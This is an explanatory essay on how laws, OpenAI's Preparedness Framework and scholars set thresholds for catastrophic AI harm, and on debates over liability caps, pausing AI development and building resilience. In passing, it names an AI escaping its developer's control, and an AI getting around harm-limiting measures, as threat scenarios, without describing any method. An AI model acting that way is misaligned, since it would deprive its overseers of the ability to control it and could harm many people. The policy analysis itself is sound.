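California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess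 and reduce such risks.

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act close to California's law, including its threshold of more than 50 people. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

OpenAI set a much higher minimum in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous AI abilities. The April 2025 version defines *severe harm* as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make known ways of causing such harm much easier, and promises safeguards before release. A model that could open up entirely new ways of causing it is rated "Critical" and needs safeguards during development too.

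Scholars who study global disasters set even higher minimums. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a definition by Bostrom and Ćirković that starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and one used by the Global Challenges Foundation that starts at the deaths of 10% of the world's population.

| Term | Minimum number of people | Minimum damage |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
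| Severe harm (OpenAI, 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković) | 10 million killed | $10 trillion |
| Global catastrophe (Global Challenges Foundation) | 10% of humanity, now about 820 million | None |

Each of these figures is a threshold for action, not an upper limit on harm. A town may issue flood warnings when its river reaches three metres, even though the water could rise higher. The Utøya gunman killed enough people to pass California's threshold, so even someone who thinks AI can do no more harm than a gun could support the law.

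Regulators can also set a maximum probability of failure. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he contrasted this with AI companies' public estimates of a 10–20% risk of extinction and the 60–70% that some of their engineers had given him in private. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

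His arithmetic seems wrong. Even 70% is only 7 million times one in 10 million, and it isn't a yearly figure. A steady yearly risk that added up to 70% over ten years would be about 11%, or roughly a million times the nuclear limit. But the gap would still be enormous even if the estimates were a hundred times too high, and a reactor failure would be much less harmful than extinction.

### Why a liability cap doesn't limit harm

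Laws sometimes contain a number that looks like an upper limit on harm. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the owners of American nuclear plants must pay for an accident. The damaged plant's insurance pays about the first $500 million, and then all the reactor owners contribute to a shared fund, for a total of about $16 billion. If the damage were greater, Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should cover the rest.

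The cap limits what the owners pay and has no effect on how far radiation spreads. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. If a similar accident had happened in the United States, most of the cost would have been above the cap.

A cap on AI companies' liability would work the same way. It might encourage investment and guarantee victims some money, but it could also make companies less careful, because they would not pay for harm beyond the cap. Liability law also cannot compensate people for extinction.

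### Slowing down, carrying on or building defences

The strongest proposals would stop the most dangerous work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction requires coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, along with a pause in advanced development until a new federal regulator had set rules. In a September 2026 poll, 68% of likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). A poll like this doesn't show how much people would give up for a pause.

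Turner proposes a milder policy, in which governments would monitor large computing facilities, license the biggest training runs and slow them down, while smaller companies kept building useful products. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked for less. They want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, so that the world can slow it if necessary.

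The case for slowing down AI development doesn't depend on knowing how bad the harm could be. Slowing down gives people time to study AI systems and build safeguards, and a government can end a pause more easily than it can undo a loss of control.

President Trump objects that American companies would lose to China, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Turner agrees that the two countries will have to coordinate, but also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down on their own. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. This difficulty is a serious problem for a worldwide ban, but a much weaker objection to developing the tools that would make an agreement possible.

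Vermeer opposes a stop for a different reason. He thinks shutting everything down makes sense only for people who don't care much about AI's benefits, and that most people care a great deal. He would not give up those benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He recommends measures that make sense whatever the risk from AI turns out to be, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. He also supports AI safety research because it would help prevent smaller and more certain harms.

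Supporters of a slowdown can answer that a delay postpones the benefits and doesn't abolish them, and that an uncertain catastrophe isn't necessarily an improbable one. Vermeer's own team could not rule out extinction by disease. Still, he is right that delay has a cost, and we can estimate how large it would have to be to outweigh the risk. For people now alive, a one-year delay is worthwhile if

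reduction in the chance of extinction × 8.2 billion > lives lost because the benefits come a year later

About 60 million people die each year. If having advanced AI a year earlier would prevent 1% of one year's deaths, a one-year delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. To save as many lives on average, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by only 0.007 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of one year's deaths, the delay would have to reduce that chance by about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases quickly, and thinks a delay would do almost nothing for safety, should therefore oppose the delay.

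Kapoor and Narayanan would mainly spend the effort on *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They argue that:

1. Nonproliferation worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, and even so it took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.
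2. AI has no equally effective bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones.
3. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would therefore need ever stricter controls, such as licences for releasing a model.
4. If the controls failed, perhaps because someone found a much cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on them would be badly prepared.
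5. Better defences would help wherever the attack came from. Examples include paying researchers to report software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Kapoor and Narayanan also use history to argue for caution about restrictions. In the 1990s, the American government tried to limit the spread of encryption software because criminals could use it. Court rulings and executive action later removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

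The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what they say about jobs but not what they say about danger. He argues that AI is abnormal because it can develop risks that even its developers don't expect, and that this can justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. His point is strongest where defenders don't know what to prepare for. DNA screening is useful against a designed virus, but it would do nothing about a means of harm nobody has thought of. Resilience also requires that enough people survive the initial harm and remain in charge.

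Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, while an order to a few AI companies is quick and politically attractive. They accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. So the two approaches can be combined, with defenders using the few months gained from restrictions to build resilience. Both sides also support independent audits and more openness from AI companies, neither of which requires agreement on the worst case.

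### What to ask when someone says "the worst it can do is X"

1. What does X measure? It could be deaths, money or a permanent loss of control over the future, and a limit on one of these doesn't limit the others.
2. Does X apply to one event, one year or all time, and to one AI system or all of them?
3. Are you talking about today's AI or about a superhuman general AI?
4. Is X the worst that has happened, the worst you consider likely, or a level that the harm can't exceed?
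5. What would stop the harm at X, and would it still work if an AI or its users tried to get around it?
6. Which ways of causing harm did you consider? Did you include combinations of them, and weapons that don't exist yet?
7. Where you had to guess a number, did you choose your best estimate or a pessimistic one?
8. How likely is it that your argument contains a mistake, and how bad could the harm be if it does?
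9. What evidence would persuade you that X is too low?
10. What would you do differently if the worst case were ten times X? If the answer is "nothing", we should be discussing how likely the harm is instead.
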